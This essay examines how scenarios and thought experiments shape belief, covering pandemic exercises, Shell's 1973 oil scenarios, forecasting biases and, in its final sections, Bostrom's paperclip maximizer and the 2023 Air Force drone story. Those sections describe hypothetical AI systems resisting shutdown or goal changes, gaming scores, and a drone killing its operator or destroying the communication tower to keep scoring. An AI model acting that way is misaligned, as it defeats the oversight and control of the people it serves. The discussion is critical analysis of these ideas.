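Seven outbreaks made headlines between 2003 and 2022 (SARS, swine flu, MERS, Ebola, Zika, Covid-19 and monkeypox). On the same assumptions, there is a 77% chance that at least one of them came within a year after a matching exercise.

The real figure could be lower, because designers favor smallpox, an eradicated disease, rather than choosing at random, which makes a match less likely. It could also be higher, since there are probably more than two exercises a year once those of national governments are included.

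People look for a matching exercise only after a pandemic has started, and by then there is nearly always a recent one to find. Any one exercise is still unlikely to be followed soon by a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19, since the chance of such an event is 2–3% a year, according to the Center for Global Development.

People who mistake these exercises for forecasts or plots also tend to forget the ones that weren't followed by a similar outbreak. Before Event 201, Johns Hopkins helped run two exercises about smallpox and one about an engineered virus based partly on Nipah. NTI's exercises used pneumonic plague in 2019 and influenza in 2020, according to HKBU Fact Check (2022), and its 2022 exercise used the little-known Akhmeta virus. Of these six exercises plus Event 201 and the monkeypox exercise, only the last two featured a pathogen resembling one that soon caused a new international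 outbreak.

NTI's date is harder to attribute to chance. If a monkeypox outbreak was equally likely to start on any day in a five-year period, it had about a 1% chance of starting within nine days of the invented date. With a one-in-ten chance of choosing monkeypox, the chance of both matches was about one in a thousand. But people would have been just as impressed if the scenario had matched the country, the death toll or the way the outbreak began, and it matched none of these. Plotters would also have had good reason not to publish the date six months in advance.

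The date added little to the exercise. NTI had already invented a country, as British officials later invented an island for Exercise Pegasus, and it could have replaced the calendar dates with "day 1" and "month 8" without changing the discussion.

Choosing the pathogen involves a more difficult compromise. An impossible enemy, like the zombies in CONPLAN 8888, will never resemble a real event, but it would have taught Event 201's players little about vaccine supply or airline routes. Designers could give an invented virus realistic properties without assigning it to a known family. That would probably be enough for practising coordination, since RAND found much the same problems whatever the disease. It would suit laboratory staff less well, because they need to know which tests and treatments might work.

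Organisers sometimes encourage people to mistake exercises for forecasts. NTI wrote in the report on its 2020 exercise that its fictional disease had spread in a way "eerily similar to COVID-19". An organisation that presents one match with real events as a sign of foresight will find it harder to dismiss the next as chance.

### What a disclaimer can do

All three scenarios were labeled as fictional. Psychologists have used short stories containing false statements about the real world to study why such labels may not be enough.

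In *Learning facts from fiction* (2003), Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger had people read stories whose characters made some correct and some wrong claims, and then answer general knowledge questions. Those who had read a wrong answer in a story were more likely to give it on the test. Some also believed they had known it before the experiment, so they remembered the information but not its source.

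Marsh and Lisa Fazio tried to prevent this in *Learning errors from fiction* (2006). Warning readers that fiction may contain errors did not make them rely on the stories any less. Using simpler stories, which should have left readers more attention for checking, did not help either. Asking readers to press a key whenever they noticed an error reduced the effect but did not remove it.

Knowing the right answer beforehand does not reliably protect readers from a story's errors either. For *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), Fazio and colleagues tested people two weeks before they read the stories. Some who had answered a question correctly, even with high confidence, later repeated an error from a story, such as the claim that Franklin invented the light bulb.

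These results suggest that a single notice at the front of a scenario will do little for someone who remembers "65 million deaths" a month later. A label beside the number should work better, particularly on slides and video clips that people may share separately. Since "not a prediction" leaves readers to guess what the organisers do believe, it would also help if the label told them, for example that a severe pandemic is likely sooner or later but this death toll is invented.

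The experiments are only a rough guide to scenarios, because Marsh and Fazio warned readers that some statements might be false without saying which, whereas scenario writers can label every invented detail. In practice, scenario writers seldom separate fact from fiction that clearly. Schoch-Spana and colleagues compare their virus's invented death rate with the real one for SARS in the same paragraph, and their disclaimer covers only the invented parts.

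The experiments studied people who absorb a false detail without noticing, which may have happened to some readers of the Daily Mail. They did not test belief in plots. The TikTok user who cited NTI's report was wrong for a different reason. Someone who thinks plotters announce their plans in public can read "fictional" on every page and take it as part of the announcement. A clearer label can't settle a disagreement about whether the organisers are honest.

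Replying to such people can also bring their claims to a wider audience. Gerts and colleagues point to earlier research in which this happened when people tried to debunk the theory linking 5G phone masts to Covid-19. When one message can address several theories, they suggest giving general information, such as how researchers develop and test vaccines. When a specific document is already circulating, a reply on the document's own page seems sensible, since most people who find the reply there will have come looking. NTI added one to its monkeypox report, and Johns Hopkins now describes Event 201 as fictional at the top of the exercise's page.

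Other organisations can expect similar accusations. PolitiFact reports repeated claims since March 2020 that exercises are cover for planned pandemics, including claims about a simulation in October 2022. In October 2026, after news reports that AI executives were preparing for a catastrophe, Health Impact News' *Is an AI False Flag Event being Planned* (2026) alleged a scheme to combine fear of AI with a fake bird flu pandemic.

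## Shell and corporate scenario planning

Shell, the Anglo-Dutch oil company, became famous for seeming to have predicted the oil crisis of 1973. That October, members of OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, cut production and raised their prices, and oil soon cost about four times as much. Shell's planners had described a similar crisis to the company's managers a year earlier. Advocates of scenario planning still commonly cite the story. Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* contrasts Shell with the other multinationals, which panicked.

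Shell's planners wanted their scenarios to be plausible, unlike people who write zombie plans. The danger is that people can come to believe a well-made story about oil prices will come true, whereas nobody finishes a zombie exercise thinking an outbreak is likely.

### What the planners did

In 1965 Shell introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, a computerised system that planned six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue. In *Scenarios*, a Harvard Business Review article, Wack (1985) explains why Shell abandoned it. Pierre Wack was the economist who led Shell's scenario work from 1971 to 1981. He thought forecasts were dangerous because they are often reasonably accurate, so managers learn to rely on them, and the forecasts then fail when the market changes most.

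Wack's first alternative, tried in France, combined two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful, and whether France would liberalise its oil market. The four resulting scenarios gave little help with decisions because both uncertainties were already obvious. Shell's top managers likewise saw nothing to act on in four global scenarios from 1971. One continued existing trends, and the others assumed much higher taxes by oil-producing countries, slow economic growth, or a shift to coal and nuclear power.

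Shell's managers regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million looking for oil that might not be there, so Wack did not think uncertainty itself had put them off the scenarios. When they considered drilling, geologists gave them theories and comparisons to judge by, but the scenarios contained only different numbers.

The team therefore tried to work out which outcomes were possible. Wack separated uncertainties from "predetermined elements", meaning events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet appeared. For example, after heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows the river can say which towns will flood over the next few days.

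The planners looked for the oil market's equivalent of that rain by asking what each country would want. American oil production had peaked, and Japan's demand for oil was growing by about 20% a year, so both countries would need more Middle Eastern oil. Saudi Arabia could supply it but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, which gave it a reason to leave oil in the ground. Iran could spend the money, but the planners expected its reserves to start falling, after which it would benefit more from raising prices than from pumping more. No country had both very large reserves and a strong reason to produce as much as consumers wanted.

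In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios. In three, a disruption came around 1975, when the oil companies were due to renegotiate prices with the producers. These differed in whether private companies, governments or nobody dealt with the problem. In the other three, there was somehow enough oil. Wack included them largely to show managers how much they would have to believe to expect business as usual.

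Shell's planners called one scenario "three miracles" because it required three unlikely conditions. Companies had to find huge reserves in every oil region at once, producers had to pump the oil whenever consumers wanted it, and no war, accident or surge in demand could disrupt supply, because there would be no spare capacity to cover a shortfall. Shell's expansion plans had relied on these conditions, but they were unstated. Its exploration staff gave each region about a 30% chance of yielding enough oil. If there were three regions and their chances were independent, the chance of success in all three would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, and the chance of meeting all three conditions would be lower still.

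### Changing managers' assumptions

The presentations went well, but over the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on them. Wack concluded that a good document was not enough, and that planners had to change the mental models managers use to make decisions, which are beliefs about how the world works, built from experience. Managers at Shell believed that demand for oil always grows, so they could agree that a shortage was possible and still order a refinery, expecting it to be busy within a year or two even if it was built too early.

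In 1973 the team tailored its message to each group of managers. It told exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, the agreements that let Shell extract oil in other countries. It told the managers of refineries, tankers and petrol stations that they were about to join a low-growth industry, where rising demand would no longer make up for a bad investment. The team also wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption arrived five or 15 years late, so that managers could estimate how much they would regret preparing too soon. More planners could do this, since people who warn of a disaster seldom work out what would be lost by preparing for it too early.

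Wack says the 1973 scenarios succeeded, but adds that the events of October convinced any managers who still had doubts. This weakens his case, because the embargo presumably changed minds at every oil company, including those that had not used scenarios.

### Whether Shell responded better

The planners correctly predicted the direction of the change and its main cause, but their date was off by two years, and accounts differ on how accurate their price was. The journalist Art Kleiner writes in *The man who saw the future* (strategy+business) that they warned of oil at up to $10 a barrel. Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, checked the scenario books and found a lower figure. The table uses Kleiner's article and Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*.

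| Estimate | Dollars per barrel |
|---|---|
| Shell study of January 1971, highest price by 1975 | 2.75 |
| Price when the planners gave their warnings, according to strategy+business | 2 |
| Highest of the January 1973 scenarios, according to Jefferson | 6.15 |
| Planners' warning in 1972 and early 1973, according to strategy+business | up to 10 |
| Actual price by 1975, according to strategy+business | 13 |

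Jefferson's figure is more trustworthy because he cites a specific document. It still represents a tripling of the price, a far better warning than the 1971 study gave.

The date of the most famous scenario is also in doubt. Wack calls Shell's 1973 scenarios "the Rapids", comparing the company that year to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend. Jefferson traces the term to a scenario book of October 1974, a year after the crisis began. But he confirms that a Shell paper warned of a threat to the industrialised world in May 1973, so Shell had given the warning before the crisis even if it adopted the name afterwards.

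Historians disagree about how much scenario planning affected Shell. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, calls the connection between the scenarios and Shell's success "questionable". Two articles by Shell insiders from 1979 and 1980 present scenarios as a fairly ordinary planning tool and do not mention Wack. His reputation as a visionary grew later, with help from business publishers and particularly from Kleiner. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, welcomes this correction but argues that Wack's own papers show his work did influence Shell.

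Scenario planning led Shell to make at least one expensive mistake. Shell's head of planning, Jimmy Davidson, later recalled that the team's early work led directly to investments in coal and nuclear power. According to Jefferson, these included a half share of Gulf General Atomics, a nuclear reactor business, in 1973. Shell concluded that the reactor could not make money at realistic prices, and its partner bought out Shell's share in 1981.

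There is also little evidence for the usual claim that the scenarios helped Shell do better than its rivals. The historian Jenny Andersson reports in *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) that a study by BP also foresaw OPEC restricting supply, and Turnbull notes that other oil companies warned governments of shortages. Kleiner points out that Shell rose from a weak financial position in the late 1960s to become one of the industry's two leaders. But that rise may have had other causes, and Kleiner admits that Shell often ignored its own scenarios.

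For *Living in the Futures* (2013), Wilkinson and Kupers interviewed almost every surviving veteran of Shell's scenario team. They write that they have "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating events better than other companies. Both had worked at Shell, one as a scenario planner for nearly a decade, so they had good reason to want such examples. They still think the practice had value, because Shell's directors had already discussed a comparable crisis when the real one arrived, and narrower scenarios about a single project or country helped directly with decisions.

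Discussing an oil shortage beforehand probably helped some Shell managers understand what was happening in 1973, but nobody has shown that the company coped better as a result. A historian could test this by comparing how quickly Shell and its competitors cancelled orders for tankers and refineries in 1973 and 1974.

Shell also used the scenarios to influence governments. In October 1973 Wack and his colleagues visited oil-consuming countries to persuade them that a crisis was likely and that they should save energy. The warning was sound, but Turnbull argues that Shell also hoped it would discourage governments from nationalising oil or interfering in its business.

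### Four futures for a bakery

Wilkinson and Kupers say that the grid many people associate with Shell, which combines two uncertainties to make four futures, was never central to the company's practice. Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s, promoted the grid later as a consultant. It is still the easiest version of scenario planning to try on a small decision.

Suppose a baker is thinking of opening a second shop beside a railway station and must choose a lease. She starts by listing the forces that will affect the shop. Some are predetermined. Builders are finishing 300 flats nearby, and a law that has already passed will raise the minimum wage in April. Others are uncertain, such as the price of flour, how many people will commute by train, and whether a supermarket will open across the road.

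The baker picks the two uncertainties that would affect the shop most, the commuters and the supermarket. Each can go two ways, so she writes a short story for each of the four possible futures. In the worst one, office workers stay at home three days a week, the supermarket sells bread at half her price, and by the second winter she is throwing away most of what she bakes.

She tests whether to sign a ten-year lease at £30,000 a year or a lease at £36,000 a year that lets her leave after two years. She estimates the shop would earn £70,000, £45,000, £32,000 or £10,000 a year before rent, depending on which future occurs. In the table, she leaves the flexible lease after two years if it is losing money.

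| Future | Ten-year lease, total result | Flexible lease, total result |
|---|---|---|
| Busy station, no supermarket | gains £400,000 | gains £340,000 |
| Busy station, supermarket | gains £150,000 | gains £90,000 |
| Quiet station, no supermarket | gains £20,000 | loses £8,000 |
| Quiet station, supermarket | loses £200,000 | loses £52,000 |

The ten-year lease does better in three of the four futures, but in the fourth it could ruin her. If she thinks all four are equally likely, both leases earn £92,500 on average, and she would probably pay for the flexible one to avoid the large loss. A single forecast of a busy station would not have shown her that loss.

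Wack would also have asked her what decides whether the supermarket comes. If she finds that it has bought the site and hired a builder, its arrival is predetermined and she can rule out two of the four futures. The flexible lease then looks much better, with an average gain of £19,000 compared with an average loss of £25,000 for the alternative.

The number of scenarios also affects how people use them. When there were three, Shell's managers were tempted to treat the middle one as the best guess, and the company settled on two from 1989. Six can be too many to take in. In his second article, Wack recalls telling a well-known futurist that the futurist's set of six was "impenetrable".

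### Why a detailed story seems likely

The baker's averages depend on how likely she thinks each future is, and writing the stories may distort that judgement. The reasons, names and dates in a good story make it easier to believe, even though each is another thing that has to happen for the story to come true.

Under the conjunction rule of probability, two events can never be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true (0.8^10). The same arithmetic applies to any long account of the future with specific dates, including AI 2027, a detailed story about the development of AI.

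People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a broader event that includes it. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 professional analysts at a 1982 forecasting conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, even though the second event is one of the ways the first could happen and so cannot be more likely.

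No single analyst contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version. The result also doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. The first group may have set its figure too low because its members hadn't thought of an invasion. In that case, the story reminded the second group of a real danger, as scenario planners hope their stories will, though it could also have led that group to overestimate how likely the danger was.

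Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even when people learn nothing new about it. For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), the psychologist John Carroll asked people before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. People thought a candidate more likely to win if they had imagined his victory. Carroll's explanation was that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind.

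If that is right, a scenario that people struggle to picture might have the opposite effect. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985). Students read about an invented disease. Those who imagined having it with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it. Those who tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. A strange scenario may therefore lead people to underestimate a real risk, particularly if they judge the risk by how easily they can picture the scenario.

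Working through detailed scenarios can lead even experts to give too much probability to too many of them. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists to do this for the future of countries such as Canada, where Quebec might have seceded. Only one of the outcomes could happen, but the probabilities they gave added up to well over 100%. The effect was stronger among the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many different ideas, than among hedgehogs, who explain most things with one. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but their readiness to see how events might turn out differently seems to have become a weakness when they were given several plausible scenarios.

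A simpler experiment shows how the excess arises. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. When students instead judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%. Dividing one possibility into several, much as a set of scenarios divides the future, leads people to think of more reasons and to give each part some extra probability.

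Futures that nobody describes, by contrast, seem less likely than they are. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each was to blame. When they removed several of the main branches, the share assigned to "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Similarly, a planner who has four vivid futures to consider is likely to give too little thought to any others.

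### Evidence that scenarios help

People's expectations are usually too narrow before they read any scenarios. In 1978, a major oil company whose forecasters Wack describes as well respected published a range for future oil demand. By 1984, actual demand was far outside that range.

Paul Schoemaker, a decision researcher who had worked with Shell's planners, argued in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) that scenarios can help with overconfidence. In his experiments, management students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. He thought planners could make use of the conjunction fallacy, since a story that seems more likely than it should may persuade an overconfident manager to consider a future he would otherwise dismiss. This works only if the manager was underestimating that future, and someone has to know when to stop so that he doesn't come to overestimate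 it.

Wider ranges are useful only if people then make better choices. *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf, 2013) compared management students who used scenario planning with others who used more traditional planning tools. The scenario group was less influenced by how a problem was worded, and its decisions were of higher quality. However, the students were working on a classroom case, so no later event could show whether they had chosen well.

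Shardul Phadnis and colleagues studied working professionals in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2015). These experts judged an investment more favourably after a scenario in which it was useful and less favourably after one in which it was not. They also tended to move towards more flexible options, as the baker did with her lease. These shifts are reassuring if the scenarios cover a fair range of futures, but if they don't, the experts' opinions will reflect the planners' choice of scenarios.

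In an experiment by Paul Goodwin, Sinan Gönül and Dilek Önkal (2019), however, optimistic and pessimistic scenarios could make people's demand forecasts and production decisions worse. The participants were making short-term forecasts from a series of past sales, where a story can distract people from good data. Shell was trying to anticipate a change that its past data could not show.

Studies of real companies are harder to interpret. A survey of 77 large companies, which Wilkinson and Kupers cite, found that formal foresight work helped firms notice change, respond to it and learn. *Corporate Foresight and Its Impact on Firm Performance* (2018), by René Rohrbeck, who also worked on that survey, and Menes Kum, reports that firms whose foresight suited their circumstances in 2008 were 33% more profitable than average seven years later. That difference is large, but it may partly reflect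 good management, since well-run companies probably do more planning of every kind. Scenarios are also only one part of foresight. No study has randomly assigned companies to use scenario planning and then followed their profits.

### Why both results can be true

Schoemaker and Tetlock seem to disagree because they measured different things. Schoemaker looked at the range of outcomes people thought possible, and Tetlock looked at the probability they gave to particular stories. A scenario can improve that range while making the probabilities less accurate.

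Suppose that in 1972 an oil manager was 90% sure that the price in 1975 would be between $2 and $3. After working through a shortage scenario, he widens his range to between $2 and $10. The actual price was about $13, which is still outside his range, but the wider range gives him much less reason to order another refinery. If he then judges three scenarios one at a time, he might give a 40% chance to a shortage, 40% to government rationing without a shortage and 50% to business as usual. Only one of these can happen, yet the probabilities add up to 130%, so they aren't fit to use in a calculation even though his price range has improved.

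The baker could make the same mistake. If the story about the unsold bread stays with her, she might raise her estimate of that future's probability from 25% to 40% and lower the other three to 20% each, even though nothing about the station or the supermarket has changed. The flexible lease would then look about £30,000 better than the ten-year one, instead of equal to it.

She can guard against this by using passenger figures and planning records to estimate how likely each uncertain outcome is before she writes any stories. Afterwards, she should make the probabilities of her futures add up to 100%, including a share for futures she has not described. Scaling the probabilities down to reach that total is not enough by itself, because the most vivid story will still have too large a share.

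It also helps to treat each story as one example of a wider group of futures. In the 1972 story, oil supplies failed around the 1975 price talks, but the actual crisis came two years earlier and began with a war. Shell was right about the more general claim that producers would soon have both the power and a reason to restrict supply. A manager who had prepared only for the date in the story would have been unprepared in October 1973.

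## The paperclip maximizer and the drone that killed its operator

The best-known scenario in AI safety is about a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips. Like Shell's story in which oil supplies failed around 1975, it is one example of a wider group, in this case machines whose goals leave no place for people. Many readers have remembered the paperclips without realizing that they were only an example. In 2023, a scenario about a military drone misled people in a different way. They understood its moral fairly well, but news sites reported it as the result of an Air Force test that nobody had run.

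### Bostrom's machine

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), discusses superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom uses paperclips as an example twice, and in neither passage does anyone ask for them. In a list of ways such a machine might differ from people, he writes that it seems "perfectly possible" for one to have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as it can, and to resist any attempt to change that goal. Later he imagines that well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the machine's goals, and it turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

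In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes an AI that manages a factory and whose makers give it the final goal of maximizing paperclip production. He also considers the obvious fix of asking for exactly a million paperclips. The machine could never be completely certain that it had made a million, so it would still have a reason to use up resources counting them again.

Two general theses lie behind the story, and Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, sets out both. The orthogonality thesis holds that a machine's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, because the same things are useful to all of them. With the steps that the story leaves unstated, the argument runs:

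1. A machine could be superintelligent and have almost any final goal.
2. Whatever the goal, the machine would usually have reasons to gather resources and to stop people from shutting it down or changing its goal.
3. People depend on resources that the machine could use, and they might try to shut it down.
4. A superintelligent machine could overcome their resistance.
5. A goal such as making paperclips gives the machine no reason to spare them.
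6. Therefore a superintelligent machine could destroy humanity while pursuing a goal that looks harmless.

The conclusion is only that a machine could destroy humanity. To conclude that one probably will, we would also need to assume that someone will build a superintelligence and that it will probably have a goal of this kind, and the paperclip story supports neither assumption.

### What an absurd machine can prove

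The paperclip maximizer works best as a counterexample to the belief that a clever enough machine would have sensible goals. But someone who thinks real intelligence includes moral insight will say that a superintelligent paperclip maker is a contradiction in terms.

A stronger argument is that a superintelligent machine could presumably answer the factual question of which plan would produce the most paperclips, just as it could work out which plan would prevent the most malaria. Someone could then build a machine that carries out whichever plan would produce the most paperclips. The critic may refuse to call that machine intelligent, but it would be just as dangerous.

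Paperclips suit this purpose because they are dull. *Squiggle Maximizer*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, explains that nobody is likely to build such a machine and that making paperclips, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, seems to involve little danger or emotion. If the machine's goal were to win a war, readers might blame the harm on the war rather than on the machine.

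The paperclip story can't show how likely such a machine is. Most possible goals may be disastrous, but developers don't pick goals at random. Most ten-letter strings are gibberish, yet nearly all those in a newspaper are words, because writers choose them. Developers choose goals less directly. They adjust a system until it behaves well in training, and several different goals might produce the same good behaviour. People who disagree about the danger often disagree about how much training narrows the range of goals, and they need evidence from real systems to settle that question.

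Economists face a similar difficulty, since their models describe worlds that don't exist. In "Credible Worlds" (2000), Robert Sugden asked how anyone can learn about real cities from Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which consists of two kinds of coin on a chequered board. A coin moves if too few of its neighbours match it. Even when each coin needs only about a third of its neighbours to match, the board soon divides into clusters. Schelling concluded that cities could become segregated even if few residents wanted that.

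Sugden answers that readers reason from the imaginary city to real ones much as they would from one real city to another. They have more reason to do so if the imaginary city is credible, meaning that it could be real given what they know about how the world works. He compares this credibility to the realism of a novel, whose characters never lived but behave as people might. The inference is also safer if the result still holds when details change, such as with a bigger board or a different threshold.

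The paperclip story could end the same way with many other goals. Alignment Forum lists a machine that eliminates cancer by vaporising everyone, one that maximizes smiles by filling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces, and one that turns all available matter into computers to solve a mathematics problem. But humanity has a good chance of surviving if the machine has little power, if its goal covers only an afternoon's work, or if it gives enough weight to what people want. Whether the story applies to a real system therefore depends on those features rather than on what the system is asked to produce.

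The story is weaker by Sugden's test of credibility, because Bostrom doesn't explain what mistake the programmers made or how it produced that particular goal. Readers have supplied their own explanations, which are often poor.

### How readers misunderstand it

Some readers think the scenario depends on somebody ordering a superintelligent machine to make paperclips, and they dismiss the danger because nobody would be so foolish. The factory in Bostrom's 2014 book makes this an easy mistake. Others accept that somebody might give the order and conclude that the danger is literal obedience, as with a genie who grants a badly worded wish. Bostrom encouraged this reading too, by ending his 2003 passage on programmers' mistakes with a warning to be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, "because we might get it".

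Bostrom's story was hardly a forecast, though still others treat it as one. The same paper concludes that people would minimise the overall risk by developing superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He thought superintelligence might protect humanity from other dangers, such as nanotechnology weapons.

In *Alternative Thought Experiments for AI Safety*, Patrick McDonald worries about newcomers who think the machine has turned evil. He suggests starting with a real case from the Puy du Fou park in France, where staff trained six rooks to pick up litter and drop it into a box that released a treat. The birds sometimes dropped in bits of wood instead. Nobody would accuse the rooks of malice, but because the park's mistake was to reward the wrong thing, readers could easily conclude that a better-designed box or a better-worded order would solve the whole problem.

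Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who wrote about a paperclip-making machine on a mailing list in March 2003, complained on Twitter in October 2022 that people had taken the story to be about careless instructions, a lesson he called false and of no value. According to Alignment Forum, he says he meant it to illustrate a failure of inner alignment, in which people try to give a system a reasonable goal but training leaves it with a different one. Giving the system the wrong goal in the first place is a failure of outer alignment.

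Evolution offers a rough comparison. It favoured ancestors who ate well enough to have children, and it left people with a taste for sweetness. That taste matched good nutrition where it evolved, but it stopped matching once people invented sweeteners and could satisfy it with diet drinks. If training a machine works like this, its makers could ask for something sensible and still get a machine that pursues something worthless.

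The encyclopedia entry has accordingly replaced the name "paperclip maximizer" with "squiggle maximizer", though most of its text is still about paperclips. Squiggles are tiny molecular shapes that nobody would ask for but that might happen to satisfy whatever goal the machine had ended up with. The new name removes the suggestion that someone asked for paperclips, but it also loses an image that anyone could picture.

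Yudkowsky's account of the original lesson is also open to question. The edit history of the Alignment Forum entry shows that editors once stated this lesson as fact and later attributed it to him. They also changed the credit for the idea from Bostrom to conversations between the two men, and then to Yudkowsky's mailing-list message. In that 2003 message, Yudkowsky remarks that making endless paperclips seems stupid to people only because of their moral outlook. This supports the orthogonality thesis but doesn't explain how training goes wrong. Bostrom's phrase about a mistake in "designing its goal system" fits an outer failure at least as well as an inner one.

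One online commenter on Yudkowsky's complaint replied that the obedience reading can also teach something true. If a machine did whatever people said, they would have to specify their goals extremely precisely, because it would exploit any gap between their words and their intentions. Real programs exploit such gaps. In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, describes a program learning to play Tetris that paused the game just before the last brick fell, so that it would never lose.

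That program didn't need a hidden goal to go wrong. Yudkowsky is right that wording a goal perfectly would not be enough, since training might not produce that goal. But a developer whose only lesson from the story was to word goals carefully would still avoid some real failures.

### Machines without a single goal

Critics also object that today's AI is nothing like Bostrom's machine. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then to follow instructions, give answers people like and complete tasks. Its code contains no goal to maximize. If someone asks a chatbot for as many paperclips as possible, it will probably respond with a question about practical limits, such as the budget.

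Most retellings understate the difference. Developers have done almost the opposite of what Bostrom recommended in 2003. He argued that a machine with a clearly identified top goal would have no reason to abandon it, and that this was a good reason to build superintelligence with an explicit goal, provided the goal was friendly.

One answer, which Bostrom gave in 2014, is that a machine might know what its programmers meant and still pursue the goal they actually gave it. This is less worrying in everyday use of language models, because they generally try to do what people mean. But their grasp of language isn't enough to show that they will keep doing so when a task rewards something else.

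A better answer is that the second premise doesn't require a single goal or an unlimited one. Whatever task an AI agent is working on, it can't finish if someone switches it off. Developers increasingly train models by rewarding them for completing long tasks, which could strengthen the tendency to work around obstacles, and researchers have already seen agents break rules to finish a job. Other training, such as teaching a model to accept being stopped, can weaken that tendency. Which effect is stronger depends on the particular model, so we can't determine it from the paperclip story.

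Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, accepts much of the objection in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He thinks AI models are psychologically more complicated than a machine with one narrow goal, because they absorb many humanlike motives and characters from their training text. He still expects danger, since a model could adopt a bad character or reach strange conclusions about how to behave. If he is right, the paperclip machine is a poor guide to what developers should look for, because developers searching for one fixed, secret goal could miss a model whose behaviour depends on the character it has adopted.

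### Points for destroying missiles

The drone story began at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on air and space combat, held in London on 23–24 May 2023. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke there. Robinson and Bridgewater reported on his talk for the society in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*.

In their account, a simulated drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator sometimes told it to leave a site alone, so the drone killed the operator. Its trainers then taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to send orders.

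As an invented example, suppose the drone scores ten points for each of ten missile sites it destroys, and the operator forbids attacks on three of them.

| What the drone does | Points |
|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 70 |
| Kills the operator and attacks all ten sites | 100 |
| Does the same after trainers add a 50-point penalty for killing the operator | 50 |
| Destroys the tower instead, which carries no penalty | 100 |

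The penalty stops one form of disobedience but leaves the reason for it in place. Trainers could remove the reason by giving points only for strikes the operator had approved. If the drone then killed the operator or destroyed the tower, the approvals would end and its score would stop rising.

That also exposes a gap in Hamilton's story. Robinson and Bridgewater describe an operator who gives the final "go/no go". If the drone needed a "go" before it could fire, killing the operator would stop it from attacking anything. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* asks whether the drone could somehow rewrite its own rules. The story makes sense if the drone fires unless someone stops it, or can ignore the need for approval. The simulation's designers would also have had to include the operator and the tower as objects the drone could destroy.

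Scharre told DefenseScoop that such programs rarely develop a higher understanding and turn on their controllers. They mostly surprise people by following directions literally or exploiting the scoring. BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* reported that the defence and AI experts its reporter consulted were all very sceptical. Some people on social media suggested that, if a test had taken place, its organisers had probably scripted the drone's actions.

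### How a thought experiment became a test

On 2 June the society added a correction. Hamilton told it that he had misspoken, that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never tested an armed AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. Full Fact could not find out who outside the military had come up with the thought experiment (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023).

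Hamilton himself therefore seems to have left out the words that would have marked the scenario as hypothetical. The society's report quotes him as saying "We were training it in simulation", and nothing in the surrounding text suggests a hypothetical case. Robinson and Bridgewater thought the example sounded like a science fiction thriller and put it under a heading about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, but they still presented it as a test. The next item in their article was an Air Force officer's project to write short stories about future wars, which they clearly introduced as fiction.

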